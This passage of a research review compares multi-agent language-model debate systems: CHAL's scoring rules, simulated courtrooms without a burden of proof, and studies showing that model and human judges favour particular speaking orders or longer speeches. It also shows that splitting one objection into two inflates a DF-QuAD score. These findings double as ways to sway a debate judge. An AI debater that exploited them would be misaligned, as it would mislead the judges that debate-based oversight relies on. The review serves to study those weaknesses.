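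*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes CHAL, which is harder to classify. A language model scores each challenge and the reply to it, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a verdict. One side wins the exchange only if it leads by a set margin. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved, and the defender must record a new uncertainty. The defender must also refute, concede or defer every challenge, so it can't leave one unanswered, though deferring may have nearly the same effect.

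CHAL also has something like a burden of production. The strength of an unsupported claim can't exceed a fixed limit, even if nobody attacks it. But a position's overall score favours having more claims. With the default settings, the score is the average strength of the position's *n* claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). A position with one claim of strength 1 therefore scores 0.5, less than the 0.545 for a position with ten claims of strength 0.6.

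| System | Unanswered argument | Tie | Limit | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, in *ArgLLM-App* | Keeps the model's score | The claim counts as true | Layers of argument | Layers |
| Qnt-Arg, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks* | Keeps the model's score | The claim counts as true | Layers of argument | Starting score and layers |
| Qlt-Arg, in the same paper | IN | No attack, so both sides can be IN | Five or ten pieces of evidence | What the final model sees |
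| CHAL, in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization* | Every challenge gets a response | Unresolved | Five rounds in the experiments | The judge's values and the number of debaters |

None of these experiments changed the rule for ties. In CHAL, the judge's values mattered a great deal. When an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated free will, the empiricist did better if the judge applied only logic, and the supernaturalist if the judge applied only ethics. OpenAI's o4-mini played all the roles.

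### Courtrooms without a burden of proof

Systems that imitate trials would be a natural place to test the legal rules on burden of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI judge needs these rules because it has to recognise when a fact is unproven and then rule against the party that had to prove it. An AI system that only picks the more likely story doesn't do either of these things.

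The courtroom systems mostly borrow the opposing roles of a trial but leave out the rule for who should lose if the evidence is balanced. In *L-MAD* (2026), which covers Japanese civil law, one lawyer must prove that a legal conclusion follows from the facts and the other must prove that it does not. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), the plaintiff always argues "yes" and the defendant "no". *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a juvenile court that predicts reoffending. The prosecution opens, the two sides alternate for six turns, and the defence has the last word.

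*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* states what each side has to prove in each of its six policy motions. If both sides fall short, however, these burdens don't determine a winner.

A rule for unproven claims has an effect only if the judge finds some claims unproven. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language-model judges too rarely return verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow it. If so, adding a burden of proof to the prompt might change few verdicts, because the judge would seldom rate the evidence as balanced.

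The debaters have a similar problem, because a tactical burden is useful only if the side that has it realises that it is losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate*, ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, estimated their own chance of winning at 73% on average after writing their opening speeches but before seeing the other side's, and at 83% by the last round. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% sure they would win. A debater that thinks it is well ahead has little reason to go back and answer a point it missed.

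### Speaking last and speaking longer

A formula gives the same result for the same graph, whichever side spoke first. Language-model judges may not be as impartial. *CRAwDAD* (2025) uses no judge, citing research in which models tended to favour the final speaker, while *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) cites research in which they favoured the side that spoke first.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the one who went second. That debater both sees the opponent's latest argument before replying and has the last word, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. OpenAI's experiment with pixels had the same problem.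 Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment also can't measure how often this effect on persuasion would lead a judge to the wrong answer.

Human judges may instead favor the side that speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap may be due to differences in the stories' difficulty.

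Early speakers also have an advantage in groups of models that debate without a judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one and took a majority vote after four rounds. When the strong model spoke first, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), speaking order affected the debaters' attitudes in the opening rounds, but the effect mostly disappeared by the end. Both results concern how debaters influence each other, so they don't contradict the finding that a judge favours the second speaker.

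The evidence on judges comes from older models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, uses newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It has the debaters speak simultaneously and shows each debate in both orders, which guards against an order effect but doesn't measure it. Even with these precautions, debate helped some judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

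Liu and colleagues also tested longer speeches. Making one side wordier moved human judges towards it by an estimated 11 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero. The wordier speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so any effect could come from the added words or the added reason. The study used language models only to screen the debates, keeping a manipulated debate if it moved at least one of six models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The screening therefore can't show how often length sways models.

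A DF-QuAD score depends on how many points a debater makes, but not on how many words the debater uses. Suppose a debater splits one objection of strength 0.5 into two, and the person drawing the graph gives each half a base score of 0.5. The attacking force rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the debater has added nothing to the case. If the claim under attack has a base score of 0.5 and no support, its final strength drops from 0.25 to 0.125.
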